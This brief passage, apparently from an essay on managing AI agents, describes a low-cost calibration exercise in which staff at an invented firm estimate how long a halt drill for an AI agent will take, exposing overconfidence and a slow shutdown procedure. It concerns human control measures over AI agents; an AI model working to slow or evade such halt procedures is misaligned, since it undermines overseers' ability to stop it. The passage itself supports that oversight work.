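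A single firm can run a small version at almost no cost. Before the invented firm's next halt drill, the finance director, the supervisor and the engineer could each write down how long they expect it to take to stop the agent, with a range they are 90% sure of. If the director writes five minutes and the drill takes fifty, the firm learns that the director was overconfident and that its halt procedure is slow.
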